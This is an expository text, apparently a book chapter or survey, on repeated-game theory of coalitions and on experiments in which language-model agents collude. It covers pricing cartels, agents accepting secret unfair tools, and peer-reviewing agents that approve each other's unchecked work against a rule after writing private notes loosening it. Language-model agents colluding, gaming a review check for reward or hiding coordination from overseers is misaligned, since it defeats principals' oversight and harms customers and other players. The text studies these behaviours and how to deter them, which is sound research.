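The same method makes an equal three-way division stable if the agents are moderately patient, although it would not be stable in a one-off vote. The agents split the 3 units equally in every round. If a pair takes everything, whichever of the two took less gets nothing from the next round on, and the other two agents get 1.5 each. The excluded agent received at most 1.5 for breaking the plan, so it gains nothing by taking part if (1 − δ)·1.5 ≤ 1, meaning δ ≥ 1/3. The punishment must also be stable. The excluded agent could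 offer another agent up to 3 units for one round to let it back in, and the agents respond by excluding the helper next. This deters the helper if (1 − δ)·3 ≤ 1.5, so δ ≥ 1/2 is enough for the entire plan.

A group can act only if all its members agree, so deterring one member is enough to stop it. Ali and Liu's plans single out one member of each possible coalition as a scapegoat and punish only that member, as if it had acted alone. Their main theorem is that, if players are patient enough, such plans can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than a certain minimum. If no two players have identical interests, this minimum is the same as in the ordinary folk theorem, so preventing joint moves is no harder than preventing individual ones.

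This result requires everyone to observe what happened and who took part. That is a substantial assumption for AI agents, since two of them may be able to coordinate without leaving a record the others can read.

### When nobody can be singled out

Scapegoating fails when members' interests coincide exactly, meaning that one member's payoff is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. Ali and Liu illustrate this with a game in which both players get 1 if they choose the right pair of actions and 0 otherwise. In the ordinary theory of repeated games, the players can remain stuck at 0 because neither can do better alone. But if they can move together, they will always choose the outcome worth 1, and no threat can deter them because any punishment would hurt both. When the players are patient, even a very small difference in their payoffs undoes this result.

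Ali and Liu concede that this might look like a "knife-edge" case. For firms it usually is, since two companies' profits rarely move together perfectly. But an operator that rewards a whole team of agents with one shared score creates this case. Threats that depend on punishing one agent and sparing another can't work there, because every agent on the team gets the same score.

In the reporting game, permanent honesty is not a perfect coalitional equilibrium at any δ. An honest agent already gets only its minimum payoff of 1, so no later punishment can leave it worse off than staying honest. If A and B collude for a single round, each gets 2 in that round and averages at least 1 afterwards, whatever the response.

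The answer changes if the two agents can't hold each other to even a one-round deal. Ali and Liu define a coalition-proof version of their concept, which excludes any joint move that some participants would break in the same round. Permanent honesty passes this test because each agent would rather report the other than collude with it for one round.

An operator can deter collusion by permanently suspending one of the two agents once it observes them colluding, which leaves that agent with 0 from then on. Colluding would earn that agent a single payoff of 2, while honest work is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, so it refuses to collude if δ is at least 1/2. The operator doesn't need to punish the other agent, which can't collude without a partner. This works only if the operator can reliably observe collusion and the agent responds to the penalty.

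### Why punishing everyone equally often fails

Game theorists call the earlier threat of permanent honesty after a betrayal a grim trigger. It deters either agent from deviating alone, but it doesn't stop the two from deviating together. Once the punishment has begun, A and B each get 1 per round, and both would gain by agreeing to collude for one round. If they can make such agreements, the threat is no longer credible.

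Ali and Liu prove a general version of this for games where all players are in the same position. If a plan makes everyone act alike after every history, it can survive joint moves only if the best outcome in which everyone acts alike would be safe without any threat of punishment. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition for every δ. When punishment falls on everyone, all the players want to end it, and again nobody can be singled out.

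Collusion can survive by switching to an unequal punishment. Suppose that after A betrays B, A has to collude alone for one round while B reports it, and then both go back to colluding. A gets 3 for the betrayal, 0 in the next round and 2 in every later round. Its average payoff from betrayal is 3(1 − δ) + 2δ², so A stays loyal if

3(1 − δ) + 2δ² ≤ 2.

This gives the same threshold as before, δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, colluding is worth 20 in total and betrayal is worth 19.2, or 12 under the grim trigger.

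The new threat is milder, but it withstands joint moves. B gets 3 while punishing A, more than the 2 it would get by forgiving A early. A accepts the punishment because refusing would only restart it. Collusion can therefore be sustained under the same condition as before, although it requires a different threat. Like a price war in a cartel, a single report may help sustain the collusion rather than end it.

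### How side payments change the result

A side payment is anything of value that one coalition member gives another for joining or staying silent. A member that gains a lot from the coalition can use side payments to compensate one that loses. Ali and Liu find that whether side payments strengthen coalitions depends on whether outsiders can see them.

In their example, a firm buys 10 units of a good per period from two suppliers, S₁ and S₂, either of which could supply all 10 at no cost. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm, so the three have $10 to divide each period. If the firm buys only once, it can play the suppliers off against each other and keep the full $10. Suppose instead that δ = 2/3 and the three want to sustain a division in which the firm keeps $4 and each supplier gets $3.

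The danger is that the firm and S₁ cut out S₂ and divide its $3 between them. If everyone sees how they share the money, the plan can respond to the exact terms:

- If the firm gets less than $4 from the new deal, the others ignore it. The firm has lost money for one period and gained nothing later, so it won't agree.
- If the firm gets $4 or more, everyone returns to the one-off outcome, in which the suppliers earn nothing. S₁ gets at most $6 once, an average of $2 per period, so it won't agree.

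No way of sharing the money satisfies both. With visible payments, the main theorem holds for every player's individual minimum, even for players whose interests would otherwise coincide. A payment from one to the other makes their interests differ, and the plan's choice of scapegoat can depend on who paid whom.

If the payment is secret, the plan can no longer respond to its terms. Suppose the firm gives S₁ the whole $10 in the first period, after which everyone returns to the one-off outcome, where the firm keeps $10 each period. S₁ averages about $3.33 and the firm about $6.67, so both gain. Other punishments fail too. Ali and Liu prove that a coalition with secret payments can always secure as much in total as it could guarantee itself if it were a single player. Here, each firm-supplier pair must therefore get the full $10, which is possible only if the firm takes everything.

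Secret payments can also prevent a group from sharing equally when it divides money by vote. Ali and Liu consider three players who divide a dollar each period, where a new division needs the consent of player 1 and at least one other. In a single vote, player 1 can take the entire dollar. With repetition, the three can sustain an equal split if δ is at least 2/3, because players 2 and 3 know that accepting a bribe now would leave them with nothing later. But if player 1 can secretly pay either of them, player 1 takes everything in every period, however patient they all are.

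In the simple majority game over 3 units, no plan is stable if every pair of agents can make secret payments to each other. Any pair can take all 3 units in a vote, so a stable plan would have to give each pair a combined average of at least 3. Adding up the three pairs counts each agent twice, so the three agents would need at least 4.5 units in total, but only 3 are available.

Secret payments can therefore hurt the principal by helping a coalition abandon honest work, since its members can share the gain in a way that outsiders can't punish. They can also help the principal by making it easier for a subgroup to abandon a larger collusive arrangement, as in Ali and Liu's application to wages. When firms can see what their rivals pay, they can jointly hold wages down by threatening a salary war against any firm that poaches workers. When only the firm and the worker know the wage, this threat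 stops working, and firms compete for workers as they would in a single period.

Two assumptions limit how directly this result applies to AI agents. It assumes that outsiders can see that a group has broken the plan, even if they can't see the payments within the group. It also assumes that the recipient of a payment gains everything the payer gives up. Ali and Liu note that if value is lost in transfers, a coalition may gain overall but be unable to make every member better off. Money paid between firms comes close to meeting the second assumption. An AI agent would more likely offer a favour, such as approving its partner's work, and it isn't clear how closely the partner's gain would match what the agent gives up.

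### A stability result for language-model agents

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which six language-model agents sorted themselves into teams to answer a question. In the main setting, two agents ran on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. The agents were allowed to form teams, so the study is about which groups last, not about collusion.

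In each round, the agents considered whether to stay in their team or move, and at most one of them moved. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. The researchers then asked each agent whether it would rather join any other existing team or work alone. If every agent preferred to stay, they counted the outcome as Nash-stable.

When agents were simply asked for their preference, they formed Nash-stable teams in 41.8% of episodes. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and telling them to compare skills, expected results and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%. Stability improved along with consistency, and agents that gave the same answer when a question was repeated were more likely to settle. Stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

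The paper's title refers to "convergence guarantees", but the models in the study don't meet the conditions for the strongest one. Guo and colleagues prove that a Nash-stable set of teams exists if, among other things, the agents' margin of error in comparing teams is less than half the smallest difference in value between teams. The models' estimated margins were 0.14 to 0.22, well above the required limit of about 0.04. A second theorem gives only a minimum probability, which Guo and colleagues put at 35% for their best prompt. That figure includes a factor of 0.90 estimated from the episodes themselves. Replacing this estimate with the factor's theoretical lower bound reduces the minimum to about 14%.

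The payoffs behind the stable teams are also doubtful. The study's formula, which subtracts a penalty for coordination, gives each of the six agents between 0.51 and 0.57 for working alone and less than 0.20 in any pair. By that measure, everyone should have worked alone, yet the average team had about two members. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the models' stated preferences settled, not how often the agents had nothing to gain by moving.

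Nash stability only covers moves by single agents. Suppose A works with C, and B works with D, but A and B would both rather work as a pair. Moving alone, A can only join B and D as a third member or work by itself. If A likes neither option better than staying with C, and B is in the same position, both pass the test for Nash stability, although they would leave together. A set of teams is *core-stable* if no group of agents would all rather leave and form a team of their own. Guo and colleagues define core stability and point out that Nash stability doesn't imply it, but none of their theorems or checks covers it. Their results don't show how often two or more of the six agents would have left together if they could.

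## Whether differing incentives break up collusion between AI agents

Every member of a coalition must meet the patience threshold, so in theory one impatient member is enough to break it up. Keppo and colleagues tested whether this happens when language models set prices, and whether other differences between sellers have a similar effect.

Most earlier experiments gave every seller the same program. In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello paired up Q-learning programs, which estimate by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the programs learned to charge high prices, punish a rival that undercut them and then return to the high price, without exchanging messages. Economists still dispute how much of this is collusion, since programs that explore too little can also end up at high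 prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models reach high prices quickly and on their own, and that small changes in prompt wording affect how high the prices go.

### Patience and information

In Keppo and colleagues' model, two sellers choose in every round between a collusive price and the competitive price, the price each would charge if they met only once. Undercutting ends the collusion for good, so collusion lasts only if each seller meets the threshold derived earlier, δ ≥ (t − c)/(t − h). This threshold rises with the collusive price, so a patient seller could accommodate a less patient one by settling for a lower collusive price, but a seller with δ = 0 would break any agreement.

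A second version of the model gives the sellers unequal information. Suppose one of them notices undercutting only with probability ρ. Its rival then stays loyal if

δ ≥ (t − c)/[t − c + ρ(c − h)].

With the payoffs of the reporting game, the threshold is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the share of betrayals the seller notices. The threshold is 0.5 if the seller notices every betrayal, 0.67 if it notices half, and 0.91 if it notices one in ten. The better-informed seller is the one tempted to betray, because its partner may not catch it.

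The sellers in the main experiments ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. In each round, a seller saw its cost, its own earlier plan and up to 100 rounds of prices, sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. The prompt set δ to 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for myopic ones. With a cost of $1 per unit, the competitive price was about $1.47, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was about $1.92. Keppo and colleagues ran each condition ten times, then repeated the main conditions five times each with GPT-5-mini. The table gives the average price relative to the competitive price.

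| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one myopic | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, but one can't see the other's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both myopic | about 0% | −29% |

Both differences lowered prices, as the model predicts, but neither lowered them to the competitive level. The model predicts a complete collapse for the pair with one myopic seller. This didn't happen, partly because customers in this market don't all switch to the cheapest seller. In one typical run, the patient DeepSeek seller charged about $1.65. Under the demand formula, the most profitable reply for a single round is then about $1.55, well above the competitive price of $1.47. The myopic seller charged $1.60. So a patient seller that keeps its price high can lead a myopic rival to charge more too.

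The GPT-5-mini results are harder to interpret. Its two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average, so far above $1.92 that they lost customers and profit. Adding a myopic seller brought the average down to $2.00. If both sellers in each pair charged their pair's average price, the mixed pair earned about 40% more than the patient pair. Unequal patience helped customers, but it probably also made the collusion more profitable. The two myopic sellers charged about $1.05, though either could have earned more in the same round by charging about $1.33, so telling GPT-5-mini to ignore the future evidently changed more than its patience.

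It is also unclear whether collusion weakens because the sellers have unequal information or because they have less of it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what both sellers could see. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full price history with a summary lowered prices more than any other single change they tried, although individual runs differed widely. Both sellers had the same information in these tests, so unequal information can't explain the drop. Keppo and colleagues did not test a pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices, so their 7% figure doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

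When Bichler and colleagues gave sellers unequal information, high prices sometimes survived. A seller with the full history set a high price, and a seller without that history worked out from its own sales how far it could raise its price and still undercut the first. The better-informed seller sometimes cut its price briefly to win back customers, then raised it again. This can keep both prices above cost even though customers in this market buy only from the cheapest seller.

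### Different algorithms

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient language model with an equally patient Q-learning program that had already trained against another Q-learning program. The two did not settle on a stable price within 1,000 rounds. The final price was 2% above the competitive level when the program had stopped learning and 8% above it when the program kept learning. These figures use the lower of the two sellers' final prices, while the table uses averages, so they make the drop in collusion look somewhat larger than it was.

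Their explanation is that the language model signals cooperation by holding its price steady, and the Q-learning program can't interpret the signal. But an experiment by Bichler and colleagues suggests that interpretation isn't necessary. They paired a language model with a fixed rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after a round without a sale. From the third round, the language model copied the rule's price. Both kept selling, so the rule kept raising its price, and by round 21 both sellers had reached the highest price the market allowed. This was a single run, but it suggests that language models can collude with a very different algorithm if its responses are easy to predict. The Q-learning program's erratic prices may have mattered more than its inability to interpret signals.

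The German petrol market offers some field evidence. Lee notes that where two stations compete, margins rose only once both had adopted pricing software. But this compares stations with and without the software, so it doesn't show what happens when two stations use different kinds.

### Different sizes and makers

Unequal capability did much less to weaken collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek seller with a version less than half its size, prices settled 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as for two large models. The mixed pair took longer to settle, averaging 458 rounds instead of 195. In a typical run, the larger model held its price fairly steady, often citing the need to avoid a price war, while the smaller one experimented more before following it. The larger model then cut its price slightly below the smaller one's to gain sales,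 but the collusion continued.

Lee tested a broader mix, using the cheapest models from four makers in markets with four sellers. Lee measured the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers captured, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the most they could earn together. Sellers captured 79% in all-Claude markets, 72% in all-Gemini markets and 24% in all-DeepSeek markets. Sellers in all-GPT markets earned slightly less than the competitive profit, but their customers didn't benefit, because prices in most of these markets drifted above what a monopolist would charge.

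Mixed markets captured 31% on average and unmixed ones 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect depended on which models Lee combined. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers captured 73%, compared with an average of 48% in the two unmixed markets. Two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers captured 33%, compared with an average of 52%. With one seller from each maker, the share fell to 2%. Lee reports only this drop as significant, and it doesn't remain significant after a correction for the seven mixtures tested. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different makers colluded about as much as matched pairs.

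In the mixed markets, Gemini sellers did the most to raise the price but did not earn the most. They all opened at 3.00, higher than any other model's average, and settled at the highest prices. DeepSeek and Claude sellers charged slightly less and earned more, much as firms outside a cartel can earn more than its members.

The Gemini sellers usually tolerated this. After round 30, they lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. Prices stayed high even though sellers mostly stopped punishing undercuts, because few of them tried to take advantage of this. The theory of repeated games instead explains loyalty by the fear of punishment. Collusion of this kind may survive large differences in what members earn, but it is vulnerable to any participant that keeps looking for a better price.

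### When sellers use the same model

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) mathematically analyzes the opposite case, in which two sellers take advice from the same language model. The language model has a tendency to recommend high prices, and retraining changes that tendency over time. A second parameter, fidelity, measures how closely each recommendation follows the tendency instead of varying at random.

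Below a critical level of fidelity, the market always ends up competitive, presumably because random variation often gives the two sellers different prices. Above that level, it can end up competitive or collusive, depending on the model's initial tendency. If fidelity is perfect, any initial tendency between the two extremes leads to full collusion. Making a model's output more consistent is normally good practice, but an operator who does so could therefore make collusion more likely.

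Infrequent retraining has a similar effect. Each update uses a larger batch of data, which averages out random fluctuations that might have pushed the market back towards competition. The width of the range of starting points with an uncertain outcome is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch 100 times as large makes the range a tenth as wide.

This result is theoretical, and Lee's experiments suggest that sharing a model isn't enough by itself to produce collusion, since half of the DeepSeek-only markets ended up near the competitive profit. The problem Cao and Hu describe arises only when the shared model already tends towards high prices, or moves that way during retraining.

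### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues reported that three patient DeepSeek sellers charged 36% above the competitive price, four charged 11% above, and five charged 3% above. They used the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, as the baseline for all three figures, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Lee gives a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers facing the same demand formula. The next table applies the formula to each market size.

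| Sellers | Competitive price | Price that maximises joint profit | Price charged | Charged above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% |

On these figures, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did. Three sellers charged $2.00, which is exactly the price that maximises their joint profit but is also a round number. Collusion still weakened from three sellers to five, and groups of five never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds. But their price was clearly above the competitive level, and the 15% figure may be an underestimate because it uses the lowest of the five final prices. Having four or five sellers therefore protects less against collusion than the original percentages suggest.

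### One participant that keeps looking for a better price

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) examines what happens when one member of an algorithmic cartel switches to a *no-regret* strategy. In the long run, such a strategy earns on average at least as much as any fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. Many standard learning programs have this property. The paper uses a no-regret strategy to represent a person who sets prices by simple trial and error.

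In their market, N sellers with no costs charge between 0 and 1, and the cheapest takes all the sales. Suppose the no-regret seller earns u per round on average. Had it always charged some price p, it would have earned p in every round in which all its rivals charged more than p. This can't average more than u, so its rivals can all have charged more than p in at most a fraction u/p of the rounds. Adding up over all possible values of p shows that the average market price can be at most

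u(1 + ln(1/u)).

Because the sellers were in equilibrium before the switch, the seller that switched can't earn more than it did before, which was 1/N if the sellers shared a profit of 1 equally. Putting u = 1/N into the formula gives a maximum price of (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. One no-regret seller therefore does little harm to a cartel of two but nearly destroys a cartel of a hundred.

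The result is similar for any seller whose profit was no higher than the median. It can fail for the most profitable seller, because the others may have threatened each other more severely than they threatened that seller. The price can then stay close to 1 after the switch.

The price can also stay close to 1 if the other sellers adapt. The argument above relies on those sellers carrying out threats they made before the switch, which keep the no-regret seller's profit low. Collina and colleagues prove that if the others know about the switch and can form a new equilibrium around the no-regret seller's behaviour, the price can remain near its maximum however many sellers there are. Language-model agents that make a new plan every round seem closer to this case than to sellers that stick to old threats, so a single no-regret participant isn't a reliable safeguard.

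Several sellers using no-regret strategies limit collusion more reliably than one does. If M sellers use such strategies, the price is at most about M/e^(M−1), whatever the other sellers do. The bound is about 0.74 for two such sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

In a small example of this kind of disruption, Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a learning rule called coin betting. The rule priced just below the language model's high price and earned 71% of the total profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped charging its high price, and both prices fell. An operator who wants this effect would probably need to add an ordinary learning program, since language models may not have the no-regret property. Bichler and colleagues built a simplified version of one language-model seller's behaviour, and it did persistently worse than a fixed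 price against some sequences of rival prices.

### Competing for the same prize

Rivalry between agents may also hinder collusion. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested this in four-player games. In one, Liar's Bar, agents take turns playing cards face down and claiming that they match a target card. Only the next agent may challenge a claim, and losing a challenge brings an agent closer to elimination. Zeng and Rudzicz offered one agent a secret tool to share with a partner, either a private channel or strategic advice, and described the tool as unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse. If it accepted, it chose a partner, which could also refuse.

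Ten of the twelve models tested accepted each tool at least 98% of the time it was offered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every time, but when a neutral description left out the unfairness, they accepted 49% to 100% of offers, depending on the model and the tool. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the tools when given the neutral description.

Refusals did prevent some pairs from forming. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude as a partner for the strategic advice at least 95% of the time, but Claude turned them down, and only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to a working alliance. One unwilling model can therefore block a coalition that needs its consent, but agents that learned to avoid it could choose another partner.

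The researchers then had four small models play with the tools. In Liar's Bar, after a pair got a private channel, its members challenged 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. In a second game, about collecting apples and keeping a river clean, the scores of players outside the pair almost stopped growing.

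Rival players still paired up because each pair could gain at the expense of the other two players. Each member could have gained by betraying its partner, since most messages revealed the sender's cards. But the game offered no reward for reporting the alliance, and the strategic advice was not to challenge a partner. The experiment therefore shows that rivals readily form pairs, but it is weaker evidence about whether those pairs would survive a serious temptation to betray each other.

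The instruction to maximise survival and points affected only some models. GPT-4.1 accepted the strategic advice 100% of the time with the instruction and 14% of the time without it. The eight open models tested, including Qwen, gave the same answers either way.

### From prices to different jobs

The pricing experiments vary patience, information, algorithms and models, but every seller has the same job and the same goal, its own profit. Agents with different jobs may have different measures of success. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* comes closer to this with an auction experiment in which three buyers and three sellers traded at the midpoint between a buyer's bid and a seller's asking price. Buyers gain from a lower midpoint and sellers from a higher one.

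Buyers and sellers colluded even in games where they couldn't message others in the same role. A seller running on Claude Opus 4 agreed with a buyer that it would ask for 40 and the buyer would bid 64, which gave a price of 52, and the seller confirmed the deal repeatedly. They disagreed about the ideal price, but both benefited from securing a trade ahead of their rivals. These examples show that agents can collude despite opposed interests on one point, but they were selected, there is no figure for how often this happened, and another language model judged which games were collusive.

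The results on patience depend on customers immediately rewarding a seller that undercuts its partner. Other jobs may lack this immediate reward. A reviewing agent, for example, depends on its principal to reward a report. If that reward is too small, as in the version of the reporting game where the reward is only 1.5, making one agent impatient has no effect.

With a payoff of 3, by contrast, differences between agents could be more effective than they are in pricing. Honesty then earns an agent 1 more than collusion in every round, whatever its partner does. A no-regret agent would therefore end up honest almost all the time, and its partner could not restore collusion by adapting, as a cartel sometimes can. But this only works if the agent learns from the reward for reporting.

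Hiding information is harder when agents review each other's work than when they set prices, because a reviewer has to see the work it reviews, while sellers can run their businesses without seeing each other's prices. An operator could still hide who produced the work, or how that agent had treated the reviewer in the past, without preventing the review. None of the pricing experiments tested this.

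Different jobs can also give agents more to offer each other. Two sellers of the same product mainly compete for one pool of profit, so each gains partly at the other's expense. But a coding agent can submit work that is quick to review, and a reviewing agent can approve it in return. Their different objectives could make this deal easier to reach, because each may be able to give the other something valuable while giving up little itself.

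## How agents that check each other's work come to collude

Agents that review each other's work can come to collude simply because approving unchecked work earns them more than following the rules.

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Two later papers, one of them *PROVE*, adopted the same game. Two agents solve separate tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and judge each other's answers. The game lasts ten episodes. In each one, the agents exchange five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters, then accept or reject each other's work. Afterwards they learn their reward and whether each verdict was right, and each writes a private note that stays in its memory.

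In Shi and colleagues' experiment, an agent may accept its partner's work only if it has received the partner's complete log of tool calls. Logs are typically between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long, but messages hold only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives and the rule requires both agents to reject. An episode counts as collusive if both accept anyway. Across ten models, this happened in 93.6% of runs.

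### Why the reward favours unchecked approval

A reviewer earns the 10 points for a verdict that matches the truth whether or not it followed the rule. If the partner's work is right with probability p, accepting it unchecked earns 10p on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). Accepting therefore earns more whenever p is above 1/2, and the better the agents are at their tasks, the more a reviewer loses by insisting on evidence. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that *PROVE* examines most closely, gets about 87% of its tasks right, so accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. If it got 95% right, the figures would be 9.5 and 0.5.

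Real models follow this pattern only loosely. On the ten task sequences that *PROVE* uses for comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%) and colluded in 82% of episodes, but Gemma 4 31B solved 86% and colluded in 14%. Across the ten models, the correlation between task success and collusion is about 0.46, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. All ten solved more than 80% of their tasks, so all had a strong incentive to accept, and their skill doesn't explain why some resisted it longer.

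Both verdicts count towards one shared score, so with p = 0.87 the averages per episode are as follows.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 17.4, 17.4 | 10, 10 |
| **A rejects** | 10, 10 | 2.6, 2.6 |

In the reporting game, an agent does best by betraying a partner that colludes, but here A gains 7.4 points by accepting, whatever B does. Mutual acceptance is the only Nash equilibrium of a single episode, so the pair needs neither patience nor threats to sustain it. This is Ali and Liu's case of members whose interests coincide exactly.

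The agents nevertheless start by rejecting, because their prompt instructs them to maximise their reward *while complying* with the rule. The feedback makes them less likely to reject. When an untrained Qwen agent rejects work without the log, its verdict is marked wrong 91% of the time. The chance that it accepts such work rises from 30% after the first correction to 83% after the third, and every agent had accepted unchecked work by the sixth episode.

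In the runs that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen agents wrote a private note loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. When a Qwen agent had been rejecting, its next decision was to accept 63.8% of the time after such a note and 11.4% of the time after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. The notes may cause the switch to accepting or only precede it, but an operator who reads them can easily anticipate it.

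### Stopping the reward or adding a penalty

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what ends collusion once it has formed. He let pairs play a shorter version of the game, with code tasks and two rounds of messages, and saved each pair's history at its second mutual acceptance. He then continued each history several times, changing one thing each time. Three models supplied 15 histories each, and the study had 1,325 runs. An automated judge found an explicit agreement to accept in only 9 of the 45 histories, so most of this collusion was tacit.

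The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
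| One new agent, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One new agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Two new agents, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion. But stopping the reward did not reliably end collusion. Even for GPT-6-Luna, where collusion fell to 56%, it fell in only 8 of the 15 histories. One Gemini agent wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then accepted.

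Simple repetition doesn't explain this persistence. Cahyono also took histories from before the first mutual acceptance, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, despite their history of rejecting. But persistence may depend on the task. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna on database searches, collusion survived a silent stop in 12 of 25 episodes and a stop with notice in only 1 of 25.

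Even with the penalty for each acceptance without the log, two agents earn more if both accept than if both reject. If the partner is right 87% of the time, accepting earns an agent 8.7 − 10 = −1.3 points from its own verdict, and rejecting earns 1.3. But an agent also gains from its partner's acceptance, so each averages 7.4 points if both accept and 2.6 if both reject. If only one accepts, it averages 0 and the one that rejects averages 10.

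These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma like the reporting game. The earlier formula gives a threshold of (10 − 7.4)/(10 − 2.6), so the pair can sustain collusion if δ is at least about 0.35. The two agents are better off both rejecting only if the penalty exceeds 14.8. The penalty therefore only partly removed the incentive to collude, but the models weren't just responding to payoffs. Adding a message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion from 66% to 19% without changing the payoffs.

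### Replacing one of the agents

Once the reward had stopped, introducing a new agent ended mutual acceptance, but only because the new agent followed the rule. Its partner still accepted unchecked work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agent that its partner was new made no difference.

Newcomers soon learned to accept as well while the reward remained in place. Collusion re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, they colluded that quickly in only 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek pairs did so in every run, whether one agent was new or both were. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. If a principal replaces one of two colluding reviewers but keeps the reward, collusion may soon return.

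Pricing programs behave very differently. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that Q-learning programs stopped colluding when they met a rival from another training run. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs with learning switched off. Swapping partners reduced collusion by 80%, measured as how far prices rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. They also question whether punishment had held the original pairs together, because the programs had never found the most profitable betrayal, which would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average.

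The contrast probably comes from what each kind of agent learns. A Q-learning program learns behavior that fits one partner's habits, while a language model that has concluded that a summary is enough evidence can apply that conclusion to anyone's work.

### What memory does

Wiping both memories ended collusion in every history. When only one part of the record was deleted, such as the chat, the private notes or the stated reasons for verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. The exception was GPT-6-Luna without the chat. Pairs without the private notes still colluded in 66% to 100% of episodes, so the notes that precede the first acceptance aren't what sustains collusion.

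The memory of having earned a reward seems to matter most. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono stopped the reward and limited how far back some agents could remember. Agents that remembered two episodes stopped colluding at once. Those that remembered five stopped gradually as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. In the sixth to tenth episodes after the reward ended, agents with full memory still colluded 72% of the time.

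An agent can also pick up a habit from a record that another agent produced. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models take over a simulated stock portfolio from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted from its instruction to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had followed the instruction when they started from scratch, but continued the drift when they inherited it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini corrected it. The study tested single agents, but the result suggests that giving a new reviewer its predecessor's memory could cancel the benefit of replacing the old one.

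Longer memory doesn't always help a coalition. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had language models play four repeated games in which each player is tempted to exploit the others. More memory reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when shown the last two rounds and 20.6% when shown the last 80. A longer history keeps old betrayals and retaliation visible. Replacing that history with invented cooperation largely restored actual cooperation, so the content of the record mattered, not just its length.

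Theory suggests the opposite for agents that learn more systematically. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, model firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, form beliefs about one another's strategies, and revise those beliefs when the evidence contradicts them. In their model, longer memory never reduces and may raise the level of collusion this learning leads to, measured by the worst-off firm's expected profit.

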